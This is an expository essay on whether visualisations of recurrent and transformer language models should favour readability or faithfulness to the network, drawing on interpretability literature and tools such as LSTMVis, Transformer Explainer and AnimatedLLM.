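# Whether visualisations of deep sequence models should be simple for readers or faithful to the network

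## What there is to draw in a sequence model, and what readable and faithful mean

A deep sequence model is a many-layered neural network that processes an ordered series of items, such as the words of a text, the bases in a strand of DNA or the chords of a song. Examples include the large language models behind today's chatbots and the recurrent networks that came before them. They all do arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and ordinary training does not assign a meaning to any single number. People who want to know why a model produced a particular output often use a visual explanation, which is a picture or interactive display meant to show the reasons.

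Researchers disagree about whether a picture of a sequence model should be simple enough for the people who will use it or true to what the network computes, even if that makes it hard to read. Neither side thinks a picture can show everything, and simple arithmetic makes the reason clear.

### A recurrent network's hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and a recurrent network takes in these vectors one at a time, in order. At every step it combines the new vector with the list of numbers left over from the step before:

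h_t = RNN(x_t, h_(t−1))

Here x_t is the vector for the token at step t, and h_t is the hidden state, the list of numbers the network holds at that point. "RNN" stands for a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple curved functions that the network repeats at every step. To predict the next word, the network multiplies h_t by a table of learned weights, adds a learned constant for each word in the vocabulary, and rescales the results into probabilities. In a plain recurrent network, any influence the first word of a sentence has on the prediction after the twentieth must pass through every hidden state in between.

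Engineers usually stack these networks, so that the hidden state of one layer becomes the input of the next. In *LSTMVis*, a paper on a display for recurrent networks, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) trained a modest example on newspaper text, with two layers of 650 states each. That gives 1,300 numbers per word, and 26,000 for a sentence of 20 words. The total rises to 52,000 if we include the cell states, because their model was an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that keeps a second list, the cell state, alongside each hidden state. Reading even the 26,000 at one number per second would take a little over seven hours, and the reader would probably learn little from it.

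### Attention, and the transformer's running vector

Attention lets a network draw on earlier positions directly instead of through a chain of hidden states. For each token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j it may draw on. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), divided by a constant that keeps the scores in a workable range. The network then turns the scores s_ij into shares that sum to one:

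a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The share a_ij is the attention weight. The output for position i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In "The cat slept", for example, if the scores at "slept" are 0 for "The", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "slept" itself, the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so "cat" gets about two thirds of the weight. But how much a word contributes also depends on its value vector. A large weight on a vector of near-zeros adds almost nothing to the output, which is one reason researchers dispute whether a map of attention weights explains an output.

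A transformer, the design behind most current language models, builds on attention. Each token starts out as a vector, and each layer revises that vector by adding to it, in two moves:

r ← r + attention(r, and the vectors at earlier positions)

r ← r + feedforward(r)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the feedforward step applies a small network to each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token, much as the recurrent network did with h_t. Each token has one vector that the layers update in turn, and its value after any layer is a hidden state, as h_t was. For a recurrent network, an illustrator has a set of lines through time to draw, while for a transformer there is a grid with tokens along one side, layers along the other, and attention weights connecting the columns.

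The grid is much bigger for a large model. Muse Glimmer is a language model with about 30 billion learned weights that Meta released openly in August 2026. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes its attention as relatively standard, so it is a fair example. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists 52 layers and a running vector of 6,656 numbers. One snapshot per layer comes to 346,112 numbers per token. For 20 tokens that is 6,922,240 numbers, about 266 times the count for the small recurrent model. Reading them at one per second would take about 80 days without a break.

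| Model | Layers | Numbers per layer and token | Numbers for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model of Strobelt and colleagues | 2 | 650 | 26,000 |
| Muse Glimmer | 52 | 6,656 | 6,922,240 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 13,332,480 |

This count also leaves out the attention weights and the numbers inside the feedforward networks. Muse Glimmer has 32 attention heads in each layer, each one a separate attention calculation with its own weights. Over 20 tokens each head produces 210 attention weights, because the first token can draw only on itself, the second on two positions, and so on. That adds 349,440 attention weights across all layers, and the feedforward networks add about 20.8 million more numbers. Twenty tokens is a very short text for a model that accepts 131,072.

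The company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the larger model in the table, in July 2026; its dimensions come from the *Kimi K3* model card. "One running vector" is a simplification for some of the newest designs, including this one. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3's layers weigh up to nine sources against each other, among them the original token vector and summaries of earlier blocks of layers, rather than simply adding to a single running sum. DeepSeek V4 instead widens the running vector's path, as described in Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

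Even after the move to transformers, some recent models have a recurrent state to draw. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces ordinary attention and compresses the past into a fixed-size state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with the same mechanism, describes how the state is updated. For each new token, the layer looks up the value stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes the difference into the state, while older contents fade.

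### Four reductions behind every picture

To turn seven million numbers into something that fits on a screen, a designer chooses which to show, transforms them, encodes them as position or colour, and names them. Most displays combine all four operations, and each can lose something that was in the network or add something that was not.

Choosing is the most visible of the four. The display of Strobelt and colleagues lets its user set a threshold and pick out the states that stay above it during a phrase. With the threshold at 0.6, a state that stays at 0.59 is left out. So is a state at −0.9, which is grouped as "off" with a state at zero, although a strongly negative value can influence the output as much as a strongly positive one. Less obviously, choosing also adds a suggestion of importance. A viewer who sees twelve highlighted states will tend to assume that those twelve produced the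 output, when the selection rule only established that their values were high. Similarly, saliency maps, which colour the input tokens by their estimated importance to the output, can lead viewers to assume that the pale words did not matter.

Transforming means computing new numbers from the old ones, for example by averaging them or projecting a vector of 650 numbers onto a flat page. Projection can make two points overlap when they are far apart in a dimension the page leaves out. Averaging can create a pattern that was not there before. If one attention head puts 0.9 of its weight on "bank" and 0.1 on "river", and another does the reverse, their average is an even split that neither head computed. A transformation can also be accurate and still reveal little. Strobelt and colleagues tried projecting all the hidden states as an overview, but found few interpretable patterns on large datasets.

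Recurrent networks are often drawn as heat maps, with one row per state and one column per word. Strobelt and colleagues objected that people read values less well from colour than from position, and that a heat map draws attention to the order of the rows. Neighbouring rows look related, but the model makes no use of the order in which it stores its states. They switched to lines whose height gives the value. Heat maps can also mislead when their colour scales differ. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, one figure has two rows of heat maps, one with a scale that ends at 0.345 and the other with a scale that ends at 0.883. The caption gives both limits, but a reader who skips it will see the strongest colour in both rows and may think the values are equal, when one is about two and a half times the other.

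Naming is the reduction that does most for the reader, and I suspect no other one smuggles in as much.

A display that labels a state "inside quotation marks" is far easier to use than one that labels it "layer 2, state 417". But the label describes only how the state behaved on some set of examples, and readers will bring to it everything the words mean to them. If the state also switches on inside brackets, the label leaves that out. Strobelt and colleagues also found that, on text and biological data, single states rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. Researchers therefore often name features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that they treat as standing for one recognisable thing, and that treatment is also a hypothesis.

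### Faithful and plausible

Every picture of a network leaves something out, so pointing out that one is incomplete is not enough to judge it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides more precise terms for criticism by separating two properties that researchers often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

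A visualisation can easily be readable without being faithful. For example, a model that sorts messages to a landlord into urgent and routine might learn in training to mark any message that ends in an exclamation mark as urgent. When a tenant writes, "The boiler is leaking into the kitchen!", the model marks the message urgent, and a saliency map colours "boiler" and "leaking" dark red. The map looks reasonable, but deleting "leaking" doesn't change the label, while deleting the exclamation mark changes it to routine. The map is plausible but unfaithful, and a landlord who trusts it won't know that the model could mark a report of a gas smell as routine because it lacks an exclamation mark.

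Another display of the same model and message could show the landlord a table of every number the network computed, in order, together with every learned weight. All the entries are correct. The influence of the exclamation mark is spread over thousands of cells, and an engineer with a computer could recalculate the verdict from the table. A picture is readable if its intended reader can understand it correctly in the time that reader has. The table is faithful but not readable, because the landlord could not understand it in time to deal with the message.

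Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people which picture is better cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation, so the people asked can only report whether the picture looks right. Comparing the picture with words that human annotators marked as important has the same defect, because the annotators mark what the model ought to have used. The argument still allows a person to delete the exclamation mark and see whether the output changes, because the result does not depend on what looks right to that person.

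They also extend the warning to tests of whether an explanation helps people. They invent a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So a display can help people decide when to rely on a model without helping them find out what is wrong with it.

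What would count as a test, then? The field had no agreed formal definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests that researchers were using:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that yields different explanations for two such models therefore fails.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its explanation changes a lot between two near-identical inputs with the same output.
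- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Researchers can then erase the words that a heat map marks as important and check whether the output changes.

None of these assumptions is safe to take for granted. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result, so identical predictions need not come from the same reasoning. Independence fails in a phrase like "not bad", where neither word has its effect alone. Jacovi and Goldberg collect the assumptions without vouching for them, and they expressly decline to endorse the one about independent contributions.

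They also think researchers had been asking for too much. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it "by definition loses information", and the two will diverge on some inputs. Researchers who look for such an input to show that a method is unfaithful will nearly always find one, and they learn little from it. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model or task (judging the tone of film reviews, perhaps) but not for another, such as answering questions. It might also be faithful on one region of inputs, or even on a single input, and unreliable elsewhere. They leave open how to quantify "enough", which is a big gap because without a threshold, someone can defend almost any picture as faithful enough.

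### Interpretable and complete

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) draw a related distinction between interpretability and completeness. Interpretability means describing a system's internals in a way people can understand, which requires simplicity and terms meaningful to the particular user. Completeness means describing the system's operation accurately, and a description is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They hold that the two are difficult to achieve together because the most accurate explanations are hard to interpret, and the easiest ones to interpret often have little predictive power.

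They agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that any explanation short of a full list of the network's operations and parameters gives something up. They say that a perfectly complete explanation is always available, because one can reveal that full list, but Jacovi and Goldberg would hardly count the list as an interpretation.

A description can be faithful without being complete. "Removing the exclamation mark turns this message routine" is short, readable and accurate, but it covers only one message and doesn't explain how the network detects the mark. A picture can likewise be both readable and faithful if it makes a narrow enough point. The two goals conflict when a reader wants a simple picture to cover a lot of behaviour, or assumes that a narrow one does.

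Gilpin and colleagues support their claim mainly by pointing to the scale of the systems, such as an image network, popular at the time, that performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. This makes the difficulty credible but does not measure it. For explanations that are themselves small models, they indicate that one could count the terms in the small model, check how often it agrees with the network, and plot one against the other. They therefore advise designers to let readers move from a simple description to a more detailed one, and evaluators to judge a method along the whole curve rather than at one convenient point.

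They also argue that it is unethical to present a simplified description in order to increase trust if users cannot understand the limits of the simplification. They cite Herman's earlier warning that human ratings favour simple descriptions and so push researchers towards persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

### What the two sides disagree about

Those who favour simplicity argue that even an accurate display conveys nothing if its users misread it or never open it, and that most people who use these models are not engineers. They think a designer should be very selective about what to show, name things in familiar words, and accept some error. Those who favour staying close to the network's internals focus on the model's failures. A label or summary that holds in ordinary cases may be wrong in the unusual case that somebody needs to explain, and a reader with only the summary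 has no way to notice. A third group tries to avoid the choice, either with displays that open from a simple layer into detailed ones or with models designed to be readable from the outset.

Part of this is a difference over purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. There a plausible but unfaithful picture may be the worst possible outcome. Someone choosing a film has less to lose. But much of the dispute turns on matters of fact, which experiments can address:

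- Do attention maps and saliency maps, the simplest pictures in wide use, show what the model used?
- When a designer shows a stand-in (a simpler model, label or text in place of the network's own numbers), does it keep matching the network on inputs that nobody checked?
- Do people without technical training understand a model better from a simple display or from a detailed one, and can they tell when a display has misled them?
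- When a model contains a known fault, which kind of picture helps people find it, locate its cause and confirm that a repair has removed it?

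## The case for simplifying the picture for its reader

People who favour simple pictures judge an explanation by what its reader can do after seeing it. Most readers will never learn what a query vector is, and an accurate display explains nothing to them if they cannot follow it. The engineers who build the displays know the network too well to guess what will confuse everyone else. Miller (2017) complains in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation looks like.

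### People explain by picking out a few causes

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite list and treat those as the explanation. One of his examples is a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky wrote for an experiment. Hilton, another psychologist, traced the story's causal chain and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People who explain the accident mention only a few of them.

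According to Miller, people want to know why one thing happened rather than something else they expected, even if they only ask "why did it happen?" He calls the expected event the foil. The explainer chooses the few causes to mention by looking for a difference between the two cases. When someone asks why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, "faulty seals" is a good answer. "There was oxygen in the atmosphere" is also true, but it is a poor answer because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles do not explode. Leaving out a real cause like this makes the explanation better for the listener.

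Miller applies the idea to software with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in photographs. The program's description of a beetle covers legs, eyes, wings and the lack of a stinger. But if a user asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", the program only needs to mention the six legs.

Miller also makes the stronger claim that lay users cannot interpret a causal chain from most AI models, however a designer presents it. If he is right, a better drawing of the whole chain will not help, and somebody has to choose what to show. He argues for this claim but does not test it, and much of his evidence concerns how people explain accidents and each other's behaviour.

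More direct evidence comes from *ReTrace* (2025), a study of the long reasoning that some language models write before they answer. Participants saw either the raw text or one of two interactive diagrams of it. The diagrams helped people summarise the model's strategy and reduced the mental effort of reading. This supports simplifying, although the diagrams showed the model's written reasoning, not the computation that produced it. A second language model also sorted the text into categories for the diagrams, so readers depend on that sorting being correct.

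### Holding the whole explanation in mind

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict standard of simplicity called simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, the person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time.

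Lipton notes that this could mean either taking in the whole model or working through a single prediction. A decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, shows the difference. A full tree four questions deep has 15 questions and 16 verdicts, and fits on one sheet of paper. A full tree 20 questions deep has over a million verdicts, too many for a person to take in, but a person can still work through any one prediction in 20 steps.

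He concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A long enough list of rules, or a linear model with enough terms, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. "Reasonable time" is a matter of opinion, but he thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Researchers still use the standard in this form. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

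Sequence models fall far short of the standard. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict text one character at a time. Their smallest single-layer network had 64 cells and about 50,000 parameters. Predicting one character takes roughly 22,000 multiplications, which would take a person about six hours at one per second.

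For anyone who wants simulatability for a sequence model, the picture, rather than the network, must be simulatable. A reader who works through a simple picture reaches the answer the picture implies, which is not guaranteed to match the network's output.

Lipton accepts that an explanation can be useful without revealing the mechanism. For example, a diagnostic program might help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases. People also explain their own decisions, perhaps by a process separate from the one that made them. But he warns against tuning explanations until they satisfy people, because the result may be plausible and misleading. His example is admissions officials attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

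### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

Lipton's warning does not apply to every short explanation. In the example of the tenant's leaking boiler, an explanation that names only the exclamation mark is true, while one that names only the word "leaking" is equally short but false.

People who favour simplicity need to defend only leaving out true detail, not showing something false. A display merely leaves out detail if everything a careful reader takes from it is correct. It shows something false if a reader who follows its conventions comes to believe something untrue about the network. Readers also draw conclusions from what is missing, however, as they do from the pale words on a saliency map.

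### Text coloured by a single cell

The pictures in the paper by Karpathy and colleagues are about as simple as a picture of a network can get. Their networks are LSTMs, and the pictures show the cell state. Each cell updates its value c at every character:

c ← f × c + i × g

Here g is a candidate for the new content, i controls how much of it the cell adds, and f controls how much of the old value the cell keeps. To make a picture, the researchers choose one cell, run the network over a passage and record the cell's value, c, at each character. They squeeze this value into the range from −1 to +1 with the tanh function, then colour the character on a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. The reader sees an ordinary page of text with coloured stretches.

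Some of these pages are clear enough to follow without any mathematics. One cell changes colour at an opening quotation mark and changes back at the closing one. It held its value over a passage of about 230 characters, even though training could pass corrections back through only 100. Another cell starts each line high and fades with every character until the line ends, like a counter. In a network trained on Linux source code, other cells switch on inside comments or grow stronger as the code becomes more deeply indented.

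The picture shows the exact state of one cell at every character and leaves out all the others. In the study's largest single-layer LSTM, which had 512 cells, that would be 511. The published cells are also not typical. The paper gives no count of readable cells, but Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% had learned something a person could interpret, which would be about 26 cells in a network of 512, and that a large portion did nothing interpretable.

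The colouring also omits the cell's output gate. An LSTM multiplies tanh(c) by this gate, a number between 0 and 1, before passing the result to the rest of the network. If the gate is near zero, a character can be deep blue while the cell contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose output gate stayed open or shut throughout, so a reader cannot tell from the colour alone how much the cell mattered at any given character.

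"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" gives indirect evidence that the line-counting cell is useful. Lines in its copy of *War and Peace* break roughly every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted the breaks much better than a model that could see only the previous 20 characters, so something in the network must track the distance. The paper did not test whether the predictions depend on this particular cell by switching it off to see whether they got worse.

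All the colours are accurate. The only mistake a reader can make is to conclude that the whole network consists of tidy counters and switches, which is easy to do when the page shows nothing else.

### Transformer Explainer: an overview that opens

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) present *Transformer Explainer*, a web page for people with no background in the subject. It runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the visitor's browser. They report over 490,000 users and a 90-person study of what people learn from the page.

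A visitor types some text, and the page splits it into tokens. It draws the tokens as bands that run from left to right, through attention and the feedforward network, to a list of candidate next tokens with their probabilities. The width of a band is proportional to the length of the vector. GPT-2 has many layers, each with several attention heads, but the overview shows one layer and one head at a time. Fading bands and a stack of cards indicate the others, which the visitor can page through.

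When a visitor clicks on the attention step, the page animates the calculation of the attention weights one stage at a time, with a grid of coloured cells for each stage. The visitor can hover over any cell to read its value. The output view works the same way. It starts with the model's raw scores and divides them by the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more or less predictable. It then discards the unlikely candidates and converts the rest to probabilities. Cho and colleagues point out that people often describe temperature as "creativity". Here, the visitor can move a slider and see how temperature changes a list of percentages.

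Instructors told Cho and colleagues that some parts of the network would overwhelm beginners, so the page reduces these to dots and lines with short notes. One of these parts is the residual connection, which adds a layer's result to the running vector. A reader who sees a band enter attention and come out changed could easily think that attention replaces the vector. The correct information appears in an animation, but only visitors who hover over the line see it. Cho and colleagues classify the connection as "auxiliary", which is debatable because every layer depends on it.

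Other parts of the page are more likely to mislead. It shows the large tables of weights as condensed heat maps, which Cho and colleagues call illustrative symbols, with the true dimensions printed underneath. A reader who takes each patch of colour for one weight will be mistaken. The attention view also includes dropout, which blanks out numbers at random during training. Engineers normally switch dropout off when a model is in use, so this step should change nothing in a live run.

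The choice of model is also a simplification. Cho and colleagues picked GPT-2 partly because its architecture is similar to that of later models such as GPT-4. What visitors learn about the numbers on screen is true of GPT-2, but not all of it applies to Kimi K3, where most layers use a different attention mechanism.

### AnimatedLLM: replaying a recording

Kasner and Dušek (2026) aim *AnimatedLLM* at an even less technical audience. They consider Transformer Explainer a tool for technical readers, although its designers made it for non-experts, which shows that designers disagree about what counts as simple.

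AnimatedLLM is a web page that animates saved results instead of running a model. Kasner and Dušek produced these results in advance by running several open models, including Olmo 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, on a set of prompts they chose. Visitors can pause the animation or step through it, in any of five languages. One view shows only how the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A more detailed view follows the tokens through the layers. Two other views explain training, one by comparing the model's prediction with the token that came next.

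The recordings preserve how each model split the prompt into tokens and what probabilities it gave to the candidates, so this part of the animation is accurate. It is less clear whether the middle of the detailed view is also accurate, because Kasner and Dušek describe the recordings as model outputs and do not say that they include hidden states or attention weights. Parts of that view may therefore show how transformers work in general rather than what this model did on this prompt. That is fine for a lesson, provided the viewer knows which parts were recorded from the model.

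Visitors to AnimatedLLM also lose the chance to experiment. Transformer Explainer lets anyone delete an exclamation mark and watch the probabilities change, but AnimatedLLM shows only prerecorded prompts, which Kasner and Dušek selected for being realistic and good for teaching. They supply scripts for recording new prompts, but their intended audience is unlikely to run them. They have tried early versions with high-school students at outreach events and report generally positive feedback, which does not establish that the students learned anything.

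### When part of the mechanism is enough

The best argument for simplifying a visualisation is that no reader needs to see the whole mechanism. Readers have a particular task, and detail that could not change what they do only distracts them.

This can be made exact. Let z stand for everything the network computed on some input, P(z) for the picture of it, and D(z) for the right decision for this reader. The picture is detailed enough if, for any two computations z and z′ that the reader might meet,

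P(z) = P(z′) implies D(z) = D(z′).

A picture is detailed enough for a reader if any two computations that look the same in it require the same action from that reader. A landlord who learns that an exclamation mark decided the network's label should stop relying on the labels, whether the network detects the mark with one hidden state or a thousand. The same picture leaves out too much for an engineer who has to repair the model, because two networks with identical one-line explanations could need different repairs.

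The argument holds only if the designer knows the reader's question, including the foil. Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Asking "why this output and not any other?" doesn't solve the problem, because a full answer would have to include every cause. None of the three displays asks its user for a foil, though a visitor to Transformer Explainer can create one by typing two versions of a sentence.

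The detail left out must also be irrelevant in every case the reader will meet, including rare ones. A designer can check this for the cases at hand but can only assume it holds for the others.

Finally, the designer has to select causes by what made the difference in the network, and people do not reliably select that way. Kahneman and Tversky gave readers different versions of the accident story and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Readers told that the victim had taken an unusual route tended to imagine a different route, and those told that he had left work early tended to imagine him leaving at a different time. Readers asked to sympathise with the other driver's family more often changed something that driver had done. A designer who copies these habits will produce explanations that feel right and may be wrong. Miller allows that, if the aim is to win a user's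 trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better. The argument from the reader's task supports leaving things out, but it does not support choosing a less likely explanation because it is more convincing.

A lesson on how language models choose their next word meets these requirements fairly easily, since the teacher sets the question and picks the examples. Finding the cause of a model's error is harder. The investigator does have a foil, the correct answer, and can ask why the model gave a different one. But the difference that explains the error could lie anywhere in the network, and a designer who chose what to leave out before the error was found could not have known which detail the investigator would need.

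## The case for staying close to the network's internals

People who want displays to stay close to the network's internals argue that if nobody can tell beforehand which detail an investigator will need, it is safest to keep the network's own numbers available. They also distrust the usual way of choosing between simple pictures, which is to ask people which one they understand or trust, because people may well choose the picture that agrees with what they already believe.

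### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes between descriptive and persuasive strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the network as closely as the chosen format allows. If the format is a decision tree fewer than ten questions deep, the descriptive explanation is the tree within that limit that agrees best with the network. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that agreement to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or patience.

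An explanation can be persuasive in this sense without being dishonest. Herman counts limits on complexity among the most common persuasive treatments, including limits meant to let a person take in the whole explanation at once. This conflicts somewhat with the first definition, where the limit of ten questions is part of the format. The more useful test is whether the designer gave up accuracy that the format would have allowed.

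Herman bases an argument about human ratings on earlier studies in which users better understood and trusted models that matched their expectations. If researchers score explanations by trust or understanding, explanations that match readers' expectations will score higher. This does no harm when readers are right about the network, but when they are wrong, an explanation that agrees with their mistake can outscore one that is faithful to the network. Other researchers then copy the methods with the best published scores, so the bias can spread through a field without anyone intending to mislead.

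A little algebra shows the size of the effect. Herman writes the reader's pull as a penalty, C × (u − e)², where u is the output the reader expects, e is the output the explanation implies, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reader trusts their own judgement. Suppose the score also includes the ordinary penalty for departing from the network's real output f:

(f − e)² + C × (u − e)²

The total is smallest at e = (f + C × u) / (1 + C). The landlord's message sorter looks for exclamation marks. When a report of a gas smell has none, the network gives it a 0.1 probability of being urgent (f), while the landlord expects 0.9 (u). With C at 0.6, the best-scoring explanation implies a probability of 0.4 (e), four times the network's figure. Any C above zero pulls the explanation away from the network unless the landlord's expectation already matches the network's output.

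Herman suggests that designers could include this penalty on purpose, so that they know how strong it is. With human ratings, nobody sets C or knows its value.

### Where the argument holds

Herman's paper contains no experiment, but Han, Ektefaie and colleagues tested something close to its main claim in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt a series of image classifiers. For each classifier, they saw a picture with highlighted regions and a score for how faithful the highlighting was. The researchers had invented the classifiers and drawn the highlights, so they could pair a very high or very low score with highlights in the right or wrong place.

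Han and colleagues found that doctors judging chest X-rays tended to trust a classifier when the highlights fell where their medical knowledge led them to look. Students judging the same X-rays tended to rely on the faithfulness score, although not all the results for laypeople were statistically significant. The pattern reversed when the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students then relied on the position of the highlights, so the effect came from knowing the subject rather than from being a doctor.

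Some of the experts' behaviour was sensible. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the classifier is probably using the wrong part, and a doctor should reject the classifier. The mistake is to trust a classifier because the highlights look right when the score beside them is close to zero. Readers outside the laboratory rarely have such a score, so the laypeople's good result may not carry over to them.

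Having no expectations doesn't protect readers much either. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) reports an experiment in which one group saw an anonymised version of a task, so they had no strong intuitions about it. They agreed with the AI's predictions about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the ordinary version.

It may help to ask people to predict what the model will do, instead of asking what they think of the explanation. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tried this in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, using models that answer a question by picking words from a passage. One model was fairly accurate. They trained another to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared, a rule no reader would expect. Some participants saw the passage with ten words highlighted using either plain gradients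 or integrated gradients, and others saw no highlights.

Without highlights, participants predicted the silly model's answer only 16% of the time. They chose the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they had seen the model's real answer after every earlier guess. Integrated gradients raised the share of correct predictions to 58%, and plain gradients raised it to 69%. For the accurate model, integrated gradients did better, with 84% against 79% for plain gradients. A researcher who tested only the accurate model would have recommended integrated gradients, even though they helped participants less with the silly model.

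These results support Herman's argument against approval ratings, but not a general case against testing explanations on people. Highlights helped readers abandon a wrong expectation, and González and colleagues could measure this because they included a model that behaved strangely. Many evaluations still have no such check. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, reports that most studies of plausibility use human ratings or comparison with human explanations.

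Replacing human judges with a fidelity score has its own problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method in which one component describes a hidden state in words and another tries to rebuild it from the description. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may be plausible and still wrong. But the two components could also develop a code of nonsense words, and then the rebuilding would succeed but a human reader would learn nothing.

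There is also no single fidelity score. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), existing criteria rank explanations differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, likewise treats the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem. A designer who cannot settle on a score can still show the network's internal values and leave the reader to interpret them.

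### LSTMVis: a line for every state

LSTMVis, the display for recurrent networks by Strobelt and colleagues, shows the words of a text along the bottom of the screen and every hidden state in the chosen layer as a line that rises and falls from word to word. The user has to suggest what the states might be tracking and then look for evidence, because the display does not label them with meanings.

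The user drags the mouse over a phrase and sets a threshold. States that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase are "on", and their lines turn blue. The user can also require the states to be off for the word just before or just after the phrase. This removes states that are on for the whole paragraph and so have little to do with the phrase.

LSTMVis then searches a large collection of text for other phrases that switch on the same states. Call the user's set of states S₁ and the threshold ℓ. For a candidate phrase that runs from word a to word b, the program collects

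S₂ = {states c whose value is at least ℓ at every word from a to b}

The program ranks the candidates by how many states S₁ and S₂ share. If two candidates tie, it puts the one with the smaller union of S₁ and S₂ first, meaning the one with fewer extra states on. It breaks any remaining ties by phrase length. To save time, it skips phrases that have too few of the S₁ states on, and it displays the 50 best matches, one per row.

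An invented example with five states shows what this rule preserves and loses. A state is on throughout a phrase if its lowest value in the phrase reaches the threshold, so the table gives only the lowest values.

| State | Selected phrase: "the old boiler" | Candidate A: "a new tenant" | Candidate B: "the front door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
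| 4 | −0.80 | −0.75 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

With the threshold at 0.3, S₁ is {1, 2, 5}. Candidate A switches on {1, 2, 3} and candidate B switches on {1, 2}. Each shares two states with the selected phrase, so they tie. B ranks first because its union with S₁, {1, 2, 5}, is smaller than A's, {1, 2, 3, 5}.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 doesn't change S₁ or B's set, but state 5 now counts as on in candidate A. A therefore shares three states with the selected phrase and moves ahead of B. State 4 has no effect at either threshold, although it is strongly negative in both the selected phrase and candidate A.

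LSTMVis also simplifies quite drastically. This can be defended because the user sets the threshold, can move it and see the matches change, and can see the original lines throughout.

### Why the order of the rows matters

Strobelt and colleagues dropped the heat map of an early prototype partly because of the order of its rows. It is easy to prove that this order is arbitrary. Write a plain recurrent network as

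h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + V x_t)

where W and V are tables of weights and f is a function applied to each number separately. The network makes its prediction from U h_t, where U is another table of weights. Let P be any reshuffling of the states and Pᵀ the operation that undoes it. Reshuffle the weights to match, with W′ = P W Pᵀ, V′ = P V and U′ = U Pᵀ. If the old hidden state was reshuffled in the same way, the new one is

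h′_t = f(P W Pᵀ P h_(t−1) + P V x_t) = f(P (W h_(t−1) + V x_t)) = P h_t

The last step works because f treats every entry alike, so reshuffling the entries before or after applying f gives the same result. The prediction is computed from U′ h′_t = U Pᵀ P h_t = U h_t, so the network still computes the same thing and only the storage order has changed. A layer with 650 states has 650! possible orders, a number with 1,548 digits.

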